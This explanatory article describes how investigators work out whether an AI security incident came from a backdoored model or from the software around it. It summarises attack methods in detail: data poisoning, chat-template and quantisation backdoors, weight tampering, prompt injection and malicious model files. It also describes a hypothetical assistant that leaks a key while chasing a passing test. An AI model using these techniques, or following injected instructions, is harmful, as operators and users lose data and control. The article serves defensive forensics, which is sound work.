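# Tracing Security Incidents to a Compromised AI Model or to the Software Around It

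## What does it mean to trace an incident to the model?

An AI system built on a language model consists of the model, which is a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and ordinary software that feeds text to the model and acts on its output. When such a system leaks data, approves a fraudulent payment or attacks another computer, the task of working out which part was responsible is called component attribution. It is a branch of AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after something has gone wrong, and it draws on older methods for collecting and analysing evidence from computers.

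The term "AI forensics" causes some confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that much of the literature uses it to mean using AI as an investigator's tool, for instance to sort or recover digital evidence. In component attribution, investigators examine the AI system itself.

### The parts a request passes through

A coding agent is a good example because it has most of the parts that any AI system has. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a request moves through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

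When the user types a request, the agent program (engineers often call it the harness) assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, the prompt holds standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and finally the user's message. Each message has a role, such as "system" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Many systems add a retrieval step, in which software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. OpenAI's server also shapes the Codex prompt by ordering the items and controlling the system message, so a single prompt can contain text from several parties.

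Next the tokenizer converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text in a fixed vocabulary. A program called the inference engine runs the tokens through the weights, the model's trained numbers, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one, usually with some randomness, and the engine repeats the calculation for the next token. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can cause a leak in one run but not in another.

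The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a shell command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the agent program executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times before it gives a final answer. Two details in Bolin's account matter to investigators. Codex confines only its own shell tool to a sandbox, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Codex also replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter, partly encrypted version, so the text the model received late in a session can differ from the text on the user's screen.

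The model component is the weights plus the files shipped with them that shape behaviour: the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template, which lays out messages and roles as one sequence. Everything else is surrounding software. This boundary is partly a convention, and *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) counts tokenization and prompt templates as software that runs before the model. Grouping these files with the weights is practical because they tend to arrive in the same download, and a change to any of them can alter the system's behaviour even when the operator's own code stays the same.

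### A leaked key and four explanations

In a hypothetical incident, a company runs a coding assistant on its own servers. It downloaded an openly published model, trained it further on company code (fine-tuning), and connected it to a store of internal documentation and a shell tool. An engineer asks the assistant to repair a failing deployment test. The assistant opens some files, retrieves a documentation page, edits the code and reports that the test now passes. During this work, the shell tool also sends a configuration file to an address outside the company. The file contains an access key to the company's cloud account. A network monitor flags the transfer the next day. The tool's log contains the command but no reason for it.

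An attacker may have compromised the model component. They could have planted examples in the fine-tuning data (data poisoning) to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a certain file name, is present. They could also have edited the weights or the chat template directly.

Alternatively, the model may not have been tampered with, and the input was malicious. In this case, called prompt injection, the documentation page or a comment in the code contained a line telling AI assistants to post the configuration file to that address, and the model followed it as if the engineer had written it. If the attacker added the line by planting a document in the store, the attack is also retrieval poisoning.

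A third possibility is that the model never generated a command for the transfer. An intruder may have altered the agent program, or a bug in the shell tool may have attached the wrong file to a legitimate upload.

The remaining explanation is that the assistant's ordinary training had rewarded getting tests to pass, so when the test kept failing on a connection error, it sent the settings to a public debugging service. This intact-model hypothesis involves no tampering, malicious text or bug. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it in their list of root causes as the null hypothesis, so that investigators don't have to assume every incident is an attack. It is easy to neglect because a company that has called in a security team is already looking for an intruder.

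All four can leave the same line in the tool's log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a similar invented case, in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. They regard separating causes that look alike from outside as the central difficulty of the analysis.

### Defining a cause by replacement

Calling part of a system "responsible" for an incident requires a testable definition. Under the usual counterfactual definition, a part is a cause of the incident if replacing it with a known-good reference, while changing nothing else, removes the behaviour. A known-good reference is a copy that investigators have independent reason to trust, such as the weights the developer originally published.

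Since sampling is random, "removes" has to refer to a probability. Let *p* be the probability of the leak when the company reruns the recorded request on the system as it was during the incident, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability after replacing part *i*. The effect of part *i* is *p* − *p*ᵢ. If a backdoor in the weights caused the leak, replacing them with trusted weights lowers the probability to about zero. Replacing the weights has little effect if the cause was a poisoned page, but removing the page stops the leak.

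Researchers who debug AI agents already use similar definitions, though mostly for the steps of a run. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes its idea of causation from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It tries several replacements for one step of a failed run, re-executes everything after that step, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement makes the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a milder intervention, which is to resample the step from the same model and measure how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

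The replacement should behave as the original part was supposed to, and no better. In *CausalFlow*, a language model writes the corrections, and a good correction can make a run succeed even when the fault began somewhere else. That is fine for repairing agents, but it can lead a security investigation to blame the wrong part. For example, putting a more cautious model into the coding assistant may stop the leak even though a poisoned page caused it.

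If the intact-model hypothesis is true, replacing any part with its reference won't help, because every part already matches its reference. The hypothesis is hard to establish because replacements also fail to help when investigators have overlooked a part, or when their trusted copy of the weights contains the same backdoor as the suspect copy.

Several parts can be causes at once. If the leak needs both a backdoor in the weights and a trigger in the repository, both are causes, because replacing the weights or deleting the trigger would stop it. A permission setting that let the shell tool contact any address is also a cause if the intended setting would have blocked the transfer. But if two documentation pages carry the same injected line and either is enough to cause the leak, deleting only one doesn't stop the leak, so a test that replaces one part at a time finds no cause.

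*DCFA* (2026), a method for finding the decisive error in a run by several cooperating agents, handles joint causes by choosing the error whose correction reduces the failure most. The two pages tie at zero, because correcting only one of them doesn't reduce the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value from game theory, which also works for parts. The investigator replaces the parts one after another, records how far the leak probability falls at each replacement, and averages the fall for each part over all possible orders. If the leak was certain before, each page scores ½, because the whole fall of 1 comes when the second page is replaced. The backdoor and its trigger also score ½ each, although there the whole fall comes at the first replacement. An investigator who reports only the scores therefore leaves out what the company most needs to know, which is that replacing either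 the backdoor or the trigger is enough to stop the leak, but both pages have to be replaced.

Some incidents don't fit the definition well. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) classifies 150 production incidents into 23 failure modes and concludes that compound AI systems fail in ways that their individual components do not. This could happen if the agent program marks retrieved text in one way and the chat template expects another, so that a documentation page reaches the model looking like an instruction from the user. Each part may match its own reference even though the two are incompatible, so only a reference for the whole combination would expose the fault.

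Tracing an incident to the model does not identify the attacker. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call that "an orthogonal step", which in conventional security rests on evidence such as the attacker's infrastructure, tools and habits. The company could prove that its weights contain a backdoor without knowing who put it there. Staeves and colleagues note that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a property was deliberate or incidental, so the company may not even know whether anyone meant to put the backdoor there.

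### Why the answer decides the repair

The company will revoke the key within the hour whatever the cause, but the remaining fixes depend on what went wrong. Rolling back the weights removes a backdoor, but if the planted examples are still in the fine-tuning data, the next training run may well restore it, so the company has to clean the data too. Neither step removes a poisoned page. To fix that, the company has to delete the page, filter what retrieval passes to the model, and restrict where the shell tool can send data. If an intruder altered the agent program, the company has to patch it and check what else the intruder touched. If the model was intact, the company has no good version to restore, so it has to train or instruct the model differently, or give it less access.

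*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery business that already routes failures this way. Confirmed failures of its customer-service agent go through an attribution stage before anyone retrains the model. This stage separates model errors from faults in the prompt or written policy, in the tools, agent program or router, and in the infrastructure. It also allows for the inspector's verdict being wrong, just as the outside address in the leaked-key case might turn out to belong to a contractor. Where feasible, the system replays the failure while varying the model, the prompt and the tools independently, and it keeps a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label when it cannot isolate the cause. If the earliest defect is in a tool, the case goes to tool repair even when the model also erred later, because the model was by then working from corrupted information and retraining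 on the case would teach it to work around a broken tool.

Jiang and colleagues sorted quality failures, and no adversary was trying to make one cause look like another. Their system is therefore better evidence that the routing can work than that it would still work during an attack.

### Where the field came from

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave what they describe as the first working definition of AI forensics, covering the scientific and legal techniques for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Their guiding questions include what sequence of events led to the failure, whether malicious action caused it, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They largely separated the model from its surroundings by dividing the subject into the training process and its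 data, the "substrate" of hardware and software that hosts the system, the application around the model, and the model itself, which someone might have manipulated or replaced in the supply chain.

Firms were a long way from using it. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations and reported that 22 of the 25 that answered the question satisfactorily lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction puts it at 25 of 28). Ten said poisoning would hurt them most, more than named any other attack. On forensics, the paper mostly lists open questions, such as whether an analyst should examine the model file, the queries, the training data, the hardware, or all the software on the machine. Microsoft had suspended its chatbot Tay after a poisoning attack, but an operator cannot always withdraw a model that already runs on customers'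 devices. Repairing a model was also difficult, because nobody knew how to check that a patched model would perform as well as the old one without the same weakness.

Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, ask two questions, "Did the AI system cause the incident?" and "Why?", and test them on a fictitious case. A drone drops parcels when its image recogniser detects a landing zone, and an attacker has retrained the recogniser so that the drone drops them on a person. They trained 30 networks for each of three conditions, using everyday image categories to stand in for landing zones and victims. Overall error was 44% with or without tampering. When the attacker's images replaced the legitimate ones for the dropping action, error on legitimate images of that class rose from about 40% to 99%, which made the tampering obvious. When the attacker added images and kept the legitimate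 ones, that error was 42%, about the same as in untampered networks. Only images resembling the attacker's target revealed the difference, and an investigator would have to think of testing them. These were small, inaccurate classifiers, but the same difficulty applies to any model with a hidden trigger.

By 2026 there was much more work, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun judged that the field had fragmented. They propose organising it by what the investigator can access, from full access to weights and training records down to inputs and outputs alone. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) starts from a single product, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, and sorts the traces OpenClaw leaves on disk into five planes. Some of those traces, such as the model's written reasoning, have no counterpart in older software.

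Staeves and colleagues built the broadest catalogue. Their Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC) merges 20 existing descriptions of how organisations build AI systems and groups the steps by the artifacts, or traces, that each leaves. Governance spans the whole life of a system. The other stages have no fixed order, so that investigators don't skip later ones because the crime seems to have happened early. The paper then rates whether existing forensic methods are adequate for answering particular questions from particular artifacts. The table gives a selection of these ratings.

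| Stage | Some of the artifacts | A question they bear on | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | audit and test results, user feedback, backups, version history | When did the abnormal behaviour first occur? | adequate |
| Data acquisition | raw data, inspection records, storage, access logs | What state was the data in on arrival? | need adapting |
| Data preparation | prepared and partly prepared data, processing pipelines | What changed in the data? | mostly need adapting |
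| Model development | final model, checkpoints, training settings, training metrics | Did someone alter the training settings, and to what effect? | new ones needed |
| Model integration | source code, compiled programs, default settings | What does the AI inside a piece of malware do? | new ones needed |
| Deployment | packaged software, compressed models, deployment pipelines | Did someone replace the model during deployment? | adequate |
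| Use | model outputs, tool traces, document stores, logs | What did the system do? | adequate |
| Use | the same, plus the inputs | Which input led to that action? | new ones needed |

The two rows for use describe the leaked-key case fairly well. Established methods can show that the assistant sent the file, but not why. The ratings are Staeves and colleagues' own judgement, and they tested the catalogue on one case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. They could place all 30 AI-related artifacts from the public record in the catalogue, but many were company policies and procedures, and nobody suspected a tampered model. We don't yet know how complete the catalogue is for a poisoning case.

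They advise starting with the conventional records and leaving the model until last, because no reliable way to analyze it exists. That is sensible when time is short. But the company with the leaked key will probably find a suspicious documentation page long before it finds a backdoor. If it stops there, it may delete the page, which was only the trigger, and leave the backdoor in place.

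## In what ways can a model be compromised?

A backdoor like the one in the leaked-key case can enter a model at almost any point from the collection of its first training text to the moment it answers a request. The point of entry determines which copies of the model carry the change and which records might reveal it. If the backdoor entered during the original training, every copy has it, including the one on the developer's website. If an attacker changed a running server, the backdoor may exist only in that server's memory and disappear when the server restarts.

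### Poisoned training data

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. Post-training then uses smaller, curated sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant or agent. An attacker who gets text into either collection can poison the model without access to the developer's computers, because the developer's own training run writes a backdoor into the weights. The code and file format don't change, and the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, matches the one the developer published. The only direct trace outside the weights is the poisoned text, if anyone kept the training data.

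Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means hundreds of millions of tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model's training set had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration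 three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work reliably at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

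The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly published assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. So the company with the leaked key can't assume that a large, mostly clean code repository would have diluted the effect of a few bad files.

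However, producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant. The team chose it because they could measure it on a model straight out of pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In another experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In its summary, Anthropic leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

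In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found a workable way to poison pretraining data through public discussion interfaces, where outsiders can add text to someone else's web page. They also estimated how much of this text survives web crawling and the filtering that developers apply before training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive post-training. Their backdoor made a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. The finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered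 prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents.

This took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish did. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the training text is about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, a different trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, still worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and results with this trigger varied a lot. At the full dose, one run scored 20.0% while the average of three was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters for this behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites both Souly and colleagues' near-constant number and a newer proposal that the effect depends on the poisoned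 fraction.

The strongest attack in Hu and colleagues' work would leave an investigator little evidence. Their most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change that mentioned in passing that a certain file path now triggers the command. Sample conversations showing the attack, which a filter could recognise by their format, worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. The trigger in the 92.7% result was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so the victim's own machine could supply it. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests with clean inputs. If the company's assistant had such a backdoor, even a complete log of the model's inputs could contain nothing malicious.

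### Changes to a finished model

In malicious fine-tuning, an attacker trains an existing model further on chosen examples and republishes the result, or gains access to a company's training job and does it there. The engine that runs the model stays the same, and so does most of the model's behaviour. The weights differ from the original, but legitimate fine-tuning changes them too, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. A training job that nobody ordered, or a dataset that nobody can account for, is better evidence. The attacker can also leave the original file unchanged and supply an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the engine loads alongside it, in which case checking the base model's hash would not reveal the attack. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) argues that a disguised adapter is all an attacker needs.

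Further training by the victim doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model worked in every test containing its trigger before clean fine-tuning and in 40% afterwards, while a version designed to last still worked in 80%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, did not remove the backdoors that remained. In one setting, it raised the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 51% to 70%.

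Further training can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes such an attack on vision encoders, the networks that turn images into numbers for other models to use. The backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder. A company that downloaded such an encoder would find nothing wrong when testing it, then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it, even on clean data. Investigators would probably suspect the company's own data first.

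In weight tampering, someone with access to the model's weight file works out which numbers to alter and overwrites them directly, without running a training job. The edit can be narrow, so the model may behave normally on everything outside its target. The file's hash changes, with no training record to account for it. Disk damage or an interrupted download would also change the hash, but random damage is more likely to make the model worse in general than to add a specific behavior useful to an attacker.

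An attacker can also tamper with the copy of the weights in memory. Flipping a single bit can change a weight's value enormously. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The file on disk stays intact and its hash still matches, so reloading the model from that file removes both the fault and the evidence of it. Faulty memory hardware can cause the same kind of error by accident. *DeepVenom* (2024), by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, which *Poison-then-Hide* cites, uses brief disturbances of weights in memory to create a lasting backdoor. A disturbance during training could have a lasting effect because the next saved copy of the model would include the resulting changes.

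Sometimes the attacker replaces the model with another that runs under the same name, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. A company that hosts its own model can detect the swap by checking the file's hash, which won't match the original's. If a supplier hosts the model, the company may have no evidence except a change in the style or quality of the answers, which a routing mistake or an unannounced upgrade by the supplier could also cause.

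Malicious inputs, whether through prompt injection or retrieval poisoning, come last in the order of events and don't change the model. The evidence therefore depends on whether the system recorded the model's full input. If the agent program saved only the user's message, and somebody has since edited the documentation page that contained the malicious text, that text may be gone.

### Model files that run code

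The file that stores a model can also contain instructions that the computer executes while loading it. Python's pickle, a common storage format, allows this. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an overview in Communications of the ACM, describes how attackers use such instructions to steal credentials or sabotage a company's software build process. Safer formats such as safetensors are designed to avoid this problem.

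The network in such a file may be sound. If the company's key had leaked this way, the program that loaded the file would have sent it, and neither the prompts nor the weights would explain the transfer. The leak would leave the traces of ordinary malware, such as an unexpected process or network connection when the model starts up, with no link to any particular request. The conclusion that "the model leaked the key" would then be true only if "model" meant the downloaded file rather than the neural network. The file's code could also rewrite the weights in memory before the first request arrives. In that case, both the code and the altered weights would be causes of the incident, but the weights on disk would be unchanged.

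A model's weights can also be altered without changing how it behaves. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research that hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights. These changes are so small that the model works as before and serves only as a container for the malware. Comparing hashes would correctly show that the weights had been altered, but the alteration would not explain anything the model did.

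### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Fogel and colleagues' own attack changes the chat template and leaves the weights and the code that loads them untouched. The template is usually a small program, written in Jinja2, that the inference engine runs for every request. In GGUF, a popular single-file format, it is stored in the same file as the weights. The researchers added a condition of fewer than ten lines. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template puts an extra instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's instructions. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template.

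Researchers tested 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights under four conditions: clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions was 90% with a clean template and 15% with the altered template and the trigger, while the altered template or the trigger alone made almost no difference. In another test, models inserted the attacker's web address in about 90% of triggered answers and never in other answers. The attack worked across four inference engines because each runs the template before the model receives any input.

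They also altered the template of a model running in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. When a developer asked the agent to "make it production ready", it did the work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script into the web page, and didn't mention the link in its explanation. This test had only five triggered runs, but the same kind of hijacking also occurred in larger tests on two standard agent benchmarks, where success rates varied widely between models.

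The extra condition in the altered template is easy to see in a line-by-line comparison with the developer's official version. Many companies customise their templates for good reasons, though, and would have to sort through harmless differences. The attack is much harder to notice from the logs, because the user's message is innocent and an agent program that records the conversation before the template runs will have no copy of the hidden instruction. Checking the weights doesn't help either, since they match their reference. In every successful attack on one of the models, Qwen3-8B, in the AgentDojo benchmark, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the planted instruction before the model acted.

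*BadTemplate* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which the template adds the attacker's instruction to the system prompt by joining two strings. Capturing the full prompt from any ordinary request should therefore reveal the instruction. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the instruction would appear only in a prompt that contained the trigger.

An investigator who replaced the weights but kept the old template would see the behaviour continue, and might conclude that the fault was in the agent program rather than the model. Replacing the whole download would stop the behaviour.

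### Backdoors that appear after conversion

Companies often convert a model before they run it, and an attacker can design a model so that converting it creates the malicious behaviour. Quantisation, the most common conversion, rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. If a quantiser rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can set such a weight to any value between 0.25 and 0.35 without affecting the quantised model.

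*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) shows how an attacker can exploit this freedom. The attacker starts with a malicious model and trains it to behave well, but restricts the training so that the weights still round to those of the malicious model. The published model is harmless until somebody quantises it. One such model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after conversion to 8 bits. The idea goes back at least to *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), which planted backdoors in image classifiers. The trigger worked on 9% to 29% of test images at full precision and on 96% to 100% at 4 bits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to the quantisation methods used in GGUF files, which many people download to run models on their own machines.

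A safety test of the published weights would miss a backdoor triggered by quantisation, because the deployed model has different weights from the tested one. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this difference. The user checks the model at full precision and quantises it later. The attacker designs the malicious behaviour to look like the usual limitations of a compressed model, so an engineer who notices it may well attribute it to quantisation.

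These attacks can work even when the company's quantisation tool hasn't been tampered with. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* also lists attacks that compromise the tool itself, for instance by manipulating which way it rounds. Whether the fault is in the weights or the software, the model behaves well before conversion and badly after it. Going back to full precision stops both kinds of attack, so it can't show which one occurred. Running the original weights through a trusted copy of the same tool can distinguish them, because the converted model will still be malicious if the weights were crafted for the attack, but not if only the tool was compromised.

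Compilation raises the same difficulty. A deep-learning compiler translates a model into a form that runs faster on particular hardware, and the translated version can give slightly different numerical results. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that exploits these differences. Before compilation, the model classifies inputs correctly even when they contain the trigger. Afterwards, it behaves the same on clean inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. An investigator who tested the compiler and the uncompiled model separately would find nothing wrong with either.

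Security engineers have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled, so that reading their source code would not reveal it. In an AI system, an attacker can leave the compiler alone and tamper only with the model.

### What has happened outside laboratories

Attackers have put harmful files on model-sharing sites. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found malware on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, in deliberately broken pickle files that the site's scanner failed to catch. *You Can't Unbake a Cake* (Shook, 2026) correctly cites this technique, which ReversingLabs named nullifAI, as an attack on the AI supply chain. But the harmful part was code that ran on the victim's computer, so the incident doesn't show that anyone had trained a model to misbehave.

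Hugging Face's scanners look for that sort of code, and they also missed Fogel and colleagues' templates. The researchers uploaded several altered models, which they later removed, and a completed scan of one raised no warning. They reported the weakness to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

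A major case began in the software around the model. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets applications call hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, the packages appeared at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38. They could steal passwords and keys and keep access to the machine. VPN Central reports that the project's public source code was clean because the attackers had got into the publishing process and added their code there. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had started five days earlier with Trivy, a security scanner.

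So far this is a conventional software compromise, which investigators can trace by conventional means, such as finding out which machines installed which version. What happened to the models is less clear. Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that the attack had affected it. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes from the company, including AI training datasets. In late April, Shook wrote that affected organisations were still trying to establish which training jobs had relied on the malicious versions, which of the resulting models were in use, and whether the attack had changed them. These are still fair questions, although his post was for the investment firm Forgepoint Capital and also recommends several security vendors, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

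None of these accounts reports an altered dataset or model, and stealing training data is different from poisoning it. But although the malicious packages were available for only three hours, someone who stole a key to a company's data store that morning could have used it to tamper with the data for as long as the key remained valid. To rule out poisoning, the company would need a record of every change to its training data and saved weights from 24 March until it replaced its keys, not just a list of the jobs that ran during those three hours.

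Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that backdoor-like attacks have "already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone uploaded a model that resembled a genuine one and gave false information. PoisonGPT shows that the attack is possible, but it didn't corrupt a popular model. Attackers did poison Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but Tay was the company's own service rather than an open model. The nullifAI files and the LiteLLM packages don't contradict Semgrep either.

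The claim therefore still holds, but it is more about detection than safety. Semgrep itself stresses that nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a set of weights, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents passed the usual capability tests. If a popular model had a well-made backdoor with an obscure trigger, the public record might look the same as it does now. A lack of reported backdoors in chat templates would be stronger evidence of safety, because anyone can read the templates. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, few enough for someone to examine them all.

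Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a harmless failure can also look like a backdoor, with the model behaving normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. The table pairs each form of compromise with an ordinary fault that an investigator could easily mistake it for.

| Form | Part altered | Typical trace | Software fault it resembles |
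|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | weights, by way of the training data | planted documents in the training data; file hash matches the published one | a bug that only unusual inputs reach |
| Malicious fine-tuning | weights, or an added adapter | unexplained training job, dataset or adapter file | a fault introduced by a routine update |
| Direct edit to weights | some of the numbers in the file | changed hash with no training run to explain it | a damaged disk or incomplete download |
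| Bit flip | weights in memory | file intact but copy in memory different; usually gone after a restart | faulty memory hardware |
| Substitution | the whole model | wrong hash, or a sudden change in the answers | a routing or version error |
| Malicious input | nothing in the model | instruction in the recorded prompt or document store | a bug in how the agent program assembles prompts |
| Code in a model file | loading instructions in the file | unexpected process or connection at start-up | a compromised software package |
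| Chat-template backdoor | the template | extra condition or text in the template; full prompt differs from the logged conversation | a prompt-formatting bug |
| Quantisation backdoor | original weights, or the quantisation tool | normal at full precision, harmful after rounding | ordinary loss of quality from compression |
| Compiler backdoor | original weights, or the compiler | compiled and uncompiled versions disagree when the trigger is present | a numerical bug in the compiler |

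## How do investigators separate a model fault from a software fault?

Most forms of model compromise look like an ordinary software fault, so investigators have to find the faulty part by experiment. They save the exact input and settings and replay them on the system as it was at the time of the incident. They then swap one component at a time for a known-good reference and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, they check the result against the dates of any changes to the system.

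Reading the logs is quicker, and many published explanations of agent failures rely on logs alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who reads a finished run can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. In ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for studying safety, the malicious text arrived in a response from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. That share doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the classified test cases delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between service responses and other routes. The company with the leaked key would face the same problem if it found a suspicious documentation page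 in most of the sessions that leaked, because the assistant might retrieve that page in most sessions anyway.

### Preserving and replaying the incident

Before repairing anything, the company should copy the weights, the chat template, the software versions, the retrieved documents, the state of the working directory and the prompt exactly as the model received it. It should also save the sampling settings, and the random seed if the engine recorded one. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a way to capture much of this automatically. Hooks in the agent framework record every model request and response and every tool call and result, in order, and the system stores them with the task and configuration. Many companies won't have such records. Microsoft points out in a post on incident response that AI systems often log little and delete it early to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators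 with less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system.

Replaying an incident can also repeat the harm. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying agent runs, by default reruns the program with the recorded model responses, but the tool calls still go to live systems. If the company replayed its leak this way, it might send the key to the attacker again. The company should replay the incident on an isolated network, with a dummy key and a stand-in for the outside address.

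Investigators can test the software or the model alone by replaying the other's recorded outputs. Suppose they rerun only the software, using the recorded model responses. If none of those responses contains a command to send the file, and the shell tool sends it anyway, the software is at fault. *Chronicle* (2026) reruns new code at chosen points of a recorded run and takes everything else from the record. Its full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the reverse test, which gives recorded tool results to a different model or prompt version and compares the conclusions.

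Recorded tool results are only useful while the model keeps making the same calls. If it opens a different file during a replay, for example, the record won't contain the result, and the tools have to run in a rebuilt copy of the original environment. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such a copy to test explanations of failures. It restores the environment to the moment before a chosen step, carries out a different action, and lets the agent continue by itself. It repeats this several times and scores the explanation by the share of replays in which the agent completes its task.

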